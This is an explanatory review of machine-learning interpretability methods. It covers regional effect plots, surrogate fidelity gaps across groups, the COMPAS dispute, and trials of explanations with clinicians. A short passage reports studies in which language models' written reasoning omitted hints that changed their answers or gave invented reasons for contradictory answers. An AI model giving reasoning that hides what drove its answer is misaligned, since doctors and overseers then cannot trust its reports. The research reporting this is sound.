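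In an example with four patients, two have version A of the gene and two have version B. One patient in each pair has diabetes. At doses of −1, 0 and 1, the adjusted curves are −3, 0, 3 for version A and 3, 0, −3 for version B, so their average is 0 at every dose. Each patient adds 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 to R, which is 72 in total. Splitting the patients by diabetes puts one patient with each gene version in each half, so R is 36 in each half and the total is still 72. Splitting them by gene puts patients with identical curves together, so the total falls to 0.

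The program tries every cut-off on every feature it may use and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search within each half. REPID produces different regions for each feature of interest, so a doctor who asked about dose and then about age would have to learn two sets. GADGET adds up the spread for all the features of interest and produces one set of regions. The user can choose which effects to study and which features may define the regions.

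Herbinger and colleagues prove that with enough splits the spread falls to zero, provided that GADGET is allowed to split on every feature that interacts with the ones under study. This could take a huge number of regions, so in practice they limit the number of levels and require a minimum number of cases in each region, which is 40 in most of their simulations. They also require each split to remove at least a set fraction of the spread that the previous split removed. If that fraction is 0.2 and the first split removed 75% of the original spread, the next has to remove at least another 15%.

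The program evaluates one split at a time, so it can stop too early. Suppose a higher dose harms women with version A of a gene and men with version B, and helps everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, splitting by gene or sex alone leaves an equal mixture of harm and benefit in each half. Neither split reduces the spread in the dose's effect, so the search ends, even though splitting by both would eliminate it.

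The program can also split on a pattern that the model learned by chance. To reduce this risk, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the recorded outcomes among the cases, retrain the model and measure the spread again. They repeat this 100 or 200 times and keep only the features whose original spread is larger than about 95% of the spreads measured after shuffling.

Correlated features cause a different problem, because partial dependence pairs every patient with every dose and can produce combinations that never occur, such as a small child on the largest adult dose. The model has no data for such cases, so its predictions for them may be erratic. Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network 30 times in a simulation with two features correlated at 0.9. GADGET made its first split on the wrong feature in 30% of the runs with partial dependence and in none with accumulated local effects (ALE).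 ALE measures how predictions change over short intervals, using only the cases that fall in each interval, and adds up the changes.

### A model of COMPAS scores

Herbinger and colleagues also tried GADGET on the records of 3,373 defendants with COMPAS scores. They trained a black box to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as a high risk for violent reoffending. Its five features were age, number of earlier crimes, whether the charge was a felony, race and gender. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men.

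GADGET first split the defendants at about age 32, then split each group by number of earlier crimes. Splitting the data into these four regions removed 86% of the spread. The gaps by race and gender seemed especially large among older defendants with many earlier crimes and among younger ones with few.

This could matter to a defence lawyer, because a gap that is small on average might be much larger for people like the client. But the black box only imitates COMPAS, and the researchers point out that they can't draw conclusions about COMPAS itself. The regions also reflect age and earlier crimes, the two features that interacted most strongly. A lawyer concerned about race could make it the only feature of interest, and GADGET would then look for regions where the racial gap is steady.

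### Why explanation methods disagree

For a patient in the drug example with gene version A and a dose of 1, the dose's effect is 0 under partial dependence and 3 on the patient's own ICE curve. SHAP splits interactions among the features involved, so it assigns 1.5 to the dose and 1.5 to the gene. None of these results is wrong, but a doctor who saw all three would have good reason to be confused.

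Correlation between features can make two kinds of plot give different effects, even without an interaction. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is one unit above average. Partial dependence changes blood sugar but leaves diabetes as it was, so the effect is 2. Another kind of plot averages the predictions for patients who really have that level of blood sugar. Of these patients, 88% have diabetes, which also raises the score, so the effect is about 2.76. Partial dependence measures how the formula uses blood sugar, while the other plot measures how much higher the score is, on average, for patients with that reading.

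Herbinger and colleagues designed GRANITE to find regions in which such methods agree. They prove that if two methods treat correlated features in the same way, any difference between their results is a weighted sum of interactions, so the difference is zero in a region without interactions. Among patients with gene version A, partial dependence, ICE curves and SHAP all give the dose a slope of 3. Splitting by diabetes also makes the two blood-sugar plots agree, because within each group blood sugar no longer helps predict who has diabetes.

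The user picks two methods, and GRANITE searches for splits as GADGET does, but minimises the difference between the two methods' results. It adds a small penalty for each region and afterwards undoes any split that reduced the difference by less than the penalty. By default, a region must hold at least 20 cases. REPID and GADGET are special cases of GRANITE, since a large spread means that ICE curves differ from their average. The calculation combines each case's value for a feature with every other case's values for the remaining features. With 1,000 cases and ten features, it needs about 10 million predictions, so the researchers usually work with a sample of 1,000 or 2,000 cases.

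They tested GRANITE on the bike-rental data with a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, with the range across the three models.

| Methods compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Importance scores with and without interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
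| Average curves that allow for correlation or ignore it | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Importance scores that allow for correlation or ignore it | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

These are large reductions, but agreement between methods can be misleading. One importance score ranked "working day" as the second most important feature, because the model relies on it. Another gave it no importance, because it can be worked out from the day of the week and whether it is a holiday. After GRANITE split the data partly by working day, both methods gave the feature no importance within any region. Herbinger and colleagues point out that the methods agreed because the feature hardly varied within regions, although it had a large effect on the predictions. If a court's model had regions based on race, an importance score calculated within each region would likewise give race no importance, even if race affected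 the predictions.

Their medical example, which uses the records of 442 people with diabetes to predict how far the disease will progress in a year, has a similar problem. Over the whole group, body measurements (body mass index and blood pressure) mattered slightly more than laboratory results, but among people with a low body mass index, laboratory results mattered far more. That could be useful to a doctor, but part of the change occurs simply because body mass index varies less within this group and so can explain less of the difference between its members.

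### Rules, boxes and clusters

Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, finds a region by starting from one case and looking for a rule that is enough to keep the black box's prediction the same. One such rule might be "if the patient is over 80 and has low blood pressure, the model predicts high risk." The rule's precision is the chance that the model gives the same prediction for other cases that fit the rule, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fit it. A precision of 95% and a coverage of 4% would mean that the rule is reliable but applies to few patients. The rule doesn't show how the risk changes within the region.

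Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Equi-explanation Maps*, divide the feature space into boxes. Their program computes a local explanation, similar to LIME's, at each corner of a box. If the explanations differ too much, it splits the box in two, and it finally merges boxes with similar explanations. For a model of heart disease with three features, this gave four regions. Cholesterol had 68% of the weight for patients aged 29 to 44 with cholesterol between 285 and 364, but only 20% for patients aged 63 to 77 with lower cholesterol. The number of corners doubles with each added feature, reaching 1,024 for ten, so the method suits models with few features.

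Across four kinds of model for heart disease, the maps had an average fidelity of 86%, compared with 49% to 62% for methods that explain a few typical cases. But Chowdhury and colleagues measured fidelity at random points in the feature space, including combinations of features that few real patients have. They also asked ten students to use the maps and MUSE's rules. The students were 8.5% more accurate at predicting the model's label with MUSE than with the maps, but 46% more accurate at naming the main features in a region with the maps. The second result is weaker evidence for the maps because the correct answers came from LIME, whose explanations the maps are designed to approximate.

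Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, group cases into clusters they call cohorts. Their program measures how much each feature matters for each case by comparing the case only with others in its cohort. It then regroups the cases and repeats the process. In their invented example, a model predicts a disease from age and family history. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, and only age matters for other young and middle-aged patients. Neither matters much for the oldest patients, whose predictions hardly change when either feature changes slightly.

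CohEx's cohorts are less stable than regions from a decision tree. Meng and colleagues ran each program several times on the same bike data and compared the groupings on a scale where 100% means identical. CohEx scored 44%, and a version of REPID scored 100%. On the invented patients, both did poorly, with 41% and 47%. Two doctors who ran CohEx on the same model could get different groups of patients. A cohort is also harder to describe than a region such as "over 65 with diabetes", because it consists of the cases nearest to a central example.

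*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a free software package of the same name that analysts can use to try regional curves. The package ranks the features, decides which need more than one curve and reports how much of the variation in the model's predictions the curves reproduce. By default, it keeps a split only if the split raises this share by at least one percentage point. For a neural network that predicts bike rentals, one curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation, and adding regions raised this to 90.2%. The reported share is useful as a warning because readers can see that the curves still miss almost a tenth of the variation.

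### Building the regions into the model

If a few curves per region can reproduce most of a black box, one could use the curves to make the predictions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model of this kind called CALM. It is an additive model in which a feature can have several curves, and the patient's other features determine which one applies. For the drug example, it could be

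risk score = baseline + dose curve for the patient's gene version + diabetes curve + blood-sugar curve

Training begins with a black box, usually XGBoost. The program then uses GADGET's measure of spread to look for each feature's regions separately, so that blood sugar can keep a single curve while dose has two. It keeps the splits that most help reproduce the black box's predictions. Finally, it discards the black box and fits the curves to the real outcomes.

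CALM's developers compared it with other models on 24 datasets, 14 for predicting a quantity (regression) and 10 for predicting a yes-or-no outcome (classification). CALM was never clearly less accurate than an additive model with one curve per feature. Where XGBoost was more accurate than the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. For example, if the additive model's typical error were 20 and XGBoost's were 10, closing 37% of the gap would reduce the error to 16.3. The classification figure is more relevant to bail and pneumonia, but it comes from only five datasets because XGBoost was no more accurate than the additive model on the other five.

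Additive models that include pairs of features were often better still. The Explainable Boosting Machine with pairs, which nearly matches boosted trees in other comparisons, clearly beat CALM on 8 of the 14 regression datasets and 3 of the 10 classification ones. CALM clearly beat it on one. The case for CALM is that it is easier to read, because it adds about eight curves on average, while the other model adds 14 or 15 two-dimensional tables. When allowed up to eight curves per feature instead of four, CALM closed more of the gap (49% in regression and 41% in classification), but in regression it had about twice as many interactions to follow.

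A feature's own curve doesn't always show the full effect of changing that feature. If blood pressure has one curve for patients under 65 and another for older patients, a doctor who compares a 64-year-old with a 66-year-old using only the age curve will miss the switch between blood-pressure curves. CALM draws a dotted line where a switch like this happens. In the bike model, moving from 6 to 7 a.m. crosses one of these lines and adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the curve for hour doesn't show.

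In an online study, 25 people, ranging from beginners to experts in machine learning, answered questions about the bike model. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with the curve and tables of an additive model with pairs. The researchers didn't vary the order in which people saw the two, so practice may explain some of the difference.

### Would such regions help a doctor or a judge?

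GADGET, GRANITE, CohEx, Effector and CALM all use the bike-rental data as an example. These data suit the methods well because the pattern changes sharply between working days and other days. In medicine, effects often change gradually. Suppose the slope for dose falls steadily from 1 at age 20 to −1 at age 80. Splitting the patients at 50 leaves a quarter of the spread, and four equal age groups leave about 6%. But the effect doesn't change abruptly at 50, and a doctor might wrongly treat patients of 49 and 51 as different. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may need many regions. For a simulated robot arm with eight features, GRANITE produced eight regions and therefore 64 curves.

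Small regions are also hard to validate. An analyst can run the black box as often as needed to draw a smooth curve for 20 patients, but the curve doesn't show whether the model's predictions for them are accurate, and 20 outcomes are too few to tell.

The programs also look for regions where curves have the same shape, which may not be the regions a doctor or judge cares about. A judge may want to compare defendants charged with theft and defendants charged with violence, even if the model treats them alike. MUSE lets the user choose the features that define the regions, and GADGET partly allows this by letting the user limit the features available for splits. The model can also be consistently wrong in a region where the effect is steady. If a pneumonia model lowered the estimated risk by the same amount for every patient with asthma, GADGET would find nothing to split, though an ordinary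 partial dependence plot would show the drop. Regions would help if the model lowered the risk for older patients with asthma and raised it for younger ones, because the average effect might then be close to zero.

Someone also has to understand the features for the regions to be useful. Herbinger and colleagues say they don't know which joint each angle of the robot arm describes, so their regions for the arm have no practical meaning, however well they separate the curves.

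None of these papers reports a test with doctors or judges. The students who used equi-explanation maps and the online participants who used CALM answered questions about a model but did not make decisions about patients or defendants.

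## Can an explanation match a model's predictions and still mislead?

Researchers usually evaluate a surrogate by its fidelity to the black box it imitates. Rudin argues that no surrogate can match a truly complex model perfectly, and that users can't tell where it is wrong. If a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a judge who applies its rules to a defendant doesn't know whether that case is among the 10% where the two disagree. Rudin concludes that the judge can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

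A surrogate's errors are likely to cluster, because simple rules tend to fail where the black box does something complicated. If the errors were scattered at random, a judge could treat each answer from a surrogate with 90% fidelity as 90% reliable. Suppose a black box has labelled 10,000 defendants, including 200 who are under 21 with a pending charge and no missed court dates. It labels all 200 high risk. The surrogate labels anyone with no missed dates low risk, so it disagrees with the black box on all 200. If it matches the black box on the other 9,800, its fidelity is 98% overall but 0% for that group.

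If F is the overall fidelity and s is the share of cases in a region, the fidelity in that region can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/s

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number.

| Overall fidelity | Lowest possible in a region with 2% of cases | With 10% of cases | With 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0% | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

MUSE's rules matched the depression network's predictions for about 80% of patients, so they could have disagreed with the network on every patient in a subgroup containing a fifth of the total. That is the worst case, and the rules probably did better, but we can't tell from the overall match rate.

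### Gaps between groups

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much fidelity varies by sex or race. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets and explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of global surrogate (an additive model and a small decision tree). The largest gap was for models predicting which law students would pass the bar exam. LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for one of the five racial groups than for students overall.

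The gaps were much smaller in the data closest to bail and medicine. For neural networks trained on court or intensive-care records, LIME's fidelity for the worse-served group was only about one point below average. But this measure can hide differences when a model gives nearly everyone the same label, so Balagopalan and colleagues also used AUC, which here measures how well the surrogate ranks the patients the black box expects to die above the others. By AUC, the gap between men and women in intensive care reached 8.1 points for a decision tree that imitated a logistic regression.

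An explanation can match a model's predictions less closely for the majority group than for the minority. In data on income, LIME's fidelity to a neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but fidelity for the worse-served sex was only 6.9 points below average. Both figures can be right only if that sex made up about two-thirds of the people in the data.

SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its shares always add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as a busy doctor might want. Retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps in three of the four datasets, but not in the court records. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) looks for causes in the data, such as small samples, missing features, and differences between the people a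 model learned from and those it is used on.

The problem also affects explanations of models that read text. In *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues tested six methods that score how much each word contributes to a prediction. They used five fairly small language models and several sets of text, including COMPAS records rewritten as short phrases. One test removes the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Explanation quality differed significantly between male and female cases in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run. In 54.8%, the difference was at least a fifth of a standard deviation, a size statisticians usually call small. Biased training text can't be the only cause, because most of the differences remained in models trained from scratch on pairs of sentences that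 were identical except for words such as "he" and "she".

It is less clear whether such gaps lead to worse decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and found that larger gaps in fidelity produced larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. But they took their assumptions about how people react to explanations from a study of a different task, and trials with real doctors are better evidence.

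Equal fidelity across groups can also mislead someone who uses a surrogate to check for bias. Suppose a black box labels 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women high risk. A surrogate wrongly moves ten of the men to low risk and ten of the women to high risk, so it labels 30 of each high risk. Its fidelity is 90% for both sexes, but the 20-point gap has disappeared. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate's gap differs from the black box's gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions have opposite signs. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the surrogate's errors in each group as well as how often they occur.

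### The same predictions from different features

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show which features a model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two features that always have the same value. Suppose that in one court's records, every defendant with a low income has a public defender and nobody else does, and that the black box labels defendants with low incomes high risk. A surrogate with the rule "if the defendant has a public defender, high risk" matches the black box on every record, although the black box doesn't use that feature.

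Features in real records often overlap, though they are rarely identical. If the two features agreed for 97% of defendants, the rule about lawyers would still have a fidelity of 97%. Such overlap is also one reason methods that measure each feature's importance can disagree.

Someone who can run the black box can learn more by changing one feature at a time. Changing "public defender" from yes to no would leave the predictions unchanged, while changing income would alter them.

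Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model judges different groups by the same criteria. That is right if an auditor has only a file of past predictions. With access to the model, the auditor could at least change the entry for race and see whether the score changes. But a model without such an entry could still infer a defendant's race from a postcode and other features, and this test would miss it.

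People draw conclusions from the features they see in an explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that most law students trusted a bail model after seeing a high-fidelity explanation that omitted race and gender, but few of those who saw the model's real rules trusted it. In the six-person test of MUSE, letting students query the model by region reduced this misplaced trust.

### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

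An explanation can also make a model appear to use race when it may not. A well-known dispute of this kind began in 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. The reporters didn't have the COMPAS formula, so they fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 people. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended, they found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

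Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate and argues that ProPublica was wrong to conclude from it that COMPAS depends on race. In these records, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate that uses race could approximate a formula that contains only those two. An explanation such as "the model predicts an arrest because this person is Black" might match the predictions well and still misdescribe how the model works.

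Rudin and colleagues identify a weakness in the regression, which sorts people into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. In their reconstruction, which outsiders can't verify, the COMPAS score falls steadily with age inside those groups. Suppose the Black defendants in the middle group were 30 on average and the white defendants 36. The raw score would be nearly 0.3 points higher at 30 than at 36, by the reconstructed curve. The regression treats both ages alike, so it could attribute that difference to race.

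They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This is good evidence against reading the regression as a description of the formula, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. A surrogate can match a model's predictions without using the same inputs, so its accuracy can't establish whether the model uses race. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the scores. Much of the rest may come from questions about work, education and drugs. Rudin and colleagues didn't have the answers to those questions, and they suspect the answers are correlated with race.

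ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on the regression. The reporters compared the scores of 7,214 people with whether they reoffended over the next two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction that they would.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium or high score, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
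| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The company equivant rejects the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. According to ProPublica, it argues that the score is equally predictive for both groups, which the third row roughly supports. ProPublica stands by the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a higher risk.

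Both sides are describing the same records correctly. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the measures are connected. Let b be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of those with higher scores who reoffend, and d the share of reoffenders who had higher scores. Then the share of non-reoffenders with higher scores is

b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × d

If v and d were both 60% for each group, the difference in b alone would produce false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. So a score that is equally predictive for both groups in the company's sense, and equally good at catching reoffenders in both, will wrongly flag a larger share of the people who don't reoffend in the group with the higher recorded rate of reoffending. That recorded rate depends partly on whom the police arrest.

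The reply to Rudin is that this disparity matters whichever features produce it. A man who would not have reoffended but stays in jail because of a high score is no better off if the score came from his age rather than his race. Rudin and colleagues strengthen this reply by showing that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Deciding what to change still requires knowing the features, since removing race from a formula that never contained it would achieve nothing. But a court can count the errors for each group without an explanation of the model.

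### Heat maps on medical images

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected a network's prediction. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not why they led to one answer over another. People who publish such maps often show only the one for the correct answer, which makes the maps look more informative than they are.

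*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the same criticism of heat maps for chest X-rays. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight an area that contains a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and a blood vessel. The doctor can't tell which of these the network used, or whether it used some quirk of the scanner instead. Doctors are likely to assume it used whatever they would have looked at. Ghassemi and colleagues think such explanations can't justify individual decisions, and recommend thorough testing of the model's performance.

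Heat maps sometimes highlight the wrong area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. All seven located the disease less accurately than a radiologist did, and the best of them did worst on small or irregular shapes. A poor match could mean that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relied on the wrong area, and this test can't distinguish the two. *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between map and network more directly, by making slight changes to X-rays. A prediction could change while its heat map stayed nearly the same.

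A heat map can still expose an obvious mistake, such as the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable".

### Reasons written by language models

A large language model can write out its reasoning for a doctor to read before it answers, but the text may leave out what determined the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

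A different test gives a more favourable result for the same generation of models. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that says yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be making up reasons for at least one answer. GPT-4o-mini did something of this kind for 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, for only 0.04%. Contradictions are easy to catch, though, and a model can leave out an influence on its answer without contradicting itself. A percentage for the faithfulness of written reasoning would therefore mean little without a description of the test.

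*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the reasons that models give for decisions about different demographic groups. The researchers ask a model to justify a decision, then ask it to justify the opposite decision about the same case. They convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate

1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

The result is close to 0 if the two justifications are nearly the same, and higher if they differ. If the average is lower for one group, the reasons given to people in that group depend less on what the model decided about them. But the measure is only a rough proxy for faithfulness, because a model that can generate a fluent justification for either decision will produce two very different texts, and so score high, even if neither contains the reason for its decision.

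Written reasons do have one advantage over a heat map, because a doctor can check the facts in them. If one reason given is that the patient has no history of asthma, but the notes record asthma, the doctor has found an error, whether or not that reason affected the answer.

### Using an explanation that is only partly right

The same defence applies to surrogates. Suppose a surrogate has the rule "patients with asthma are low risk", and it matches a pneumonia model for only 85% of those patients. The rule is still useful, because a doctor alarmed by it can ask the hospital to run the model on asthma patients and see what it predicts. The absence of a rule about asthma is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, since the model may still treat asthma as protective. An imperfect explanation is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Rudin accepts part of this,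 and suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The problem she raises, that users can't tell where a surrogate fails, is also partly fixable. Software that has both the black box's label and the surrogate's can warn the doctor when they differ. That works for one patient at a time, but for a hospital studying the rules before adopting a model, reporting fidelity by region would be more useful. In this invented example, the overall fidelity is 95%.

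| Region | Patients | Black box: high risk | Surrogate: high risk | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 600 | 60 | 60 | 99% |
| 65 or over, no kidney disease | 300 | 90 | 90 | 96% |
| 65 or over, kidney disease | 100 | 80 | 48 | 68% |

The last row shows that the rules are a poor guide to the model's predictions for older kidney patients and make the model look less cautious than it is. A doctor could rely on the rules for younger patients and look at the model's own predictions for the rest. Balagopalan and colleagues advise developers to check fidelity separately for each group and to choose the measure carefully.

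Fidelity by region is also easier to obtain than accuracy by region. It requires only the two models' predictions, so a court can calculate it even for defendants whom judges kept in jail. If a region has only 20 real cases, an analyst can create more by varying their features slightly, as long as the new cases still resemble real people. A supplier could choose regions that make the explanation look good, so the court or hospital should be able to request fidelity for regions it chooses.

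## Do doctors decide better when they see explanations?

Even a faithful explanation is useful to a doctor only if it improves decisions. Doctors can make mistakes by following a model's wrong prediction (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). A good explanation would lead them to follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance.

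Average accuracy can't show whether an explanation does this. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and three groups of doctors each diagnose all 100. Every group sees the model's predictions, and two also see an explanation. The table shows how many patients each group diagnoses correctly.

| What the doctors see | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | All 100 patients |
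| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Prediction and explanation A | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Prediction and explanation B | 64 | 12 | 76 |

Both explanations raise doctors' accuracy by four points. Explanation A only persuades doctors to follow the model more often, whether it is right or wrong, while explanation B helps them catch its mistakes. The difference matters most for groups of patients on whom the model does badly. If the model were right about only half of the patients over 80, and doctors reacted to its right and wrong predictions as before, they would diagnose 55% of those patients correctly with explanation A, 60% with no explanation and 70% with explanation B.

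A trial therefore has to include some wrong advice and report those cases separately. It also needs a group that sees predictions without explanations, to show which of the two helped. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment in which all the advice was accurate. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better after seeing marks that showed where the problem was. But because the advice was always accurate, marks that only persuaded doctors to follow it would have had the same effect.

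### Chest X-rays and biased models

The best-known trial that included wrong advice is reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that regulatory guidance had suggested that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, although nobody had shown that they do.

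The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to get enough oxygen. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without an AI prediction, to measure how well participants did unaided. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone, according to the medical news site MDedge. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray.

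The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. When participants saw predictions from these models, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the unaided level. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, the physician Azra Bihorac (2026) writes that the heat maps did little to recover this loss. With an ordinary model and heat maps, accuracy was 4.4 points above the unaided level, but the predictions alone may account for much of that gain.

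The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heat maps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who saw colour over the bones instead of the lungs had a reason to distrust the diagnosis, but most evidently didn't act on it. Perhaps they assumed the model had detected something real there, since a heat map doesn't show what the model detected.

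### Annotated brain scans

A later experiment gave a more favourable result. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Fifty were radiologists, and 75 were doctors from other fields or trainees. Each person read the same 50 cases in three sessions, in random order: once without AI, once with only a prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Comparing each person's results across the sessions removes differences in skill between groups.

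In the study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, the annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved both accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. If a doctor working alone were right about 80% of such scans, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to 7.36 to 1, or about 88%. However, the 1.84 figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the effect of the prediction as well as the annotations.

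Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance. That may depend partly on the mix of cases, because the advice was right for 80% of the scans. With that mix, a doctor who rejects right advice 15% of the time and accepts wrong advice 50% of the time would make six errors of under-reliance and five of over-reliance in 50 scans, despite being much more likely to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. If the model were right only half the time, over-reliance would cause most of the same doctor's errors.

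Under-reliance is still a problem among specialists. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, while extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own assessments. If a radiologist's suspicion of pneumonia and a model's prediction of it are based on the same shadow, the prediction adds less evidence than it seems to. An annotation might help by showing the radiologist that both were based on the same shadow.

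Heat maps helped brain surgeons less. Jin and Fatehi trained a model to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans, and asked 35 neurosurgeons to read 25 scans each. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports that the surgeons graded 82.5% of scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone was right 88.0% of the time, so surgeons who saw its predictions were already almost as accurate as it was. To do much better, they would have had to spot its mistakes, and the heat map gave them little help with that.

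The review also shows how limited the evidence is. It rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the most rigorous studies compared the effects of three types of explanation on 118 participants, none of whom were experts.

### Moles and rashes

Most people find a language model's written explanation easier to read than a heat map, and the explanation can affect what they do even if it is not faithful. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors.

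The members of the public decided, with and without AI, whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. One group saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Each of the other groups also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to people's accuracy.

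| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people defer to the AI, as explanation A did in the invented example. They look best in the last column, but the other two columns show this deference. People deferred even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation said that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson could see the mismatch without knowing that harmless moles can have it too.

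A more accurate AI would make this problem harder to notice. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, the advantage of written explanations over a confidence figure alone would grow from 2.9 points to about 4.2, even though each wrong answer would mislead people just as easily as before.

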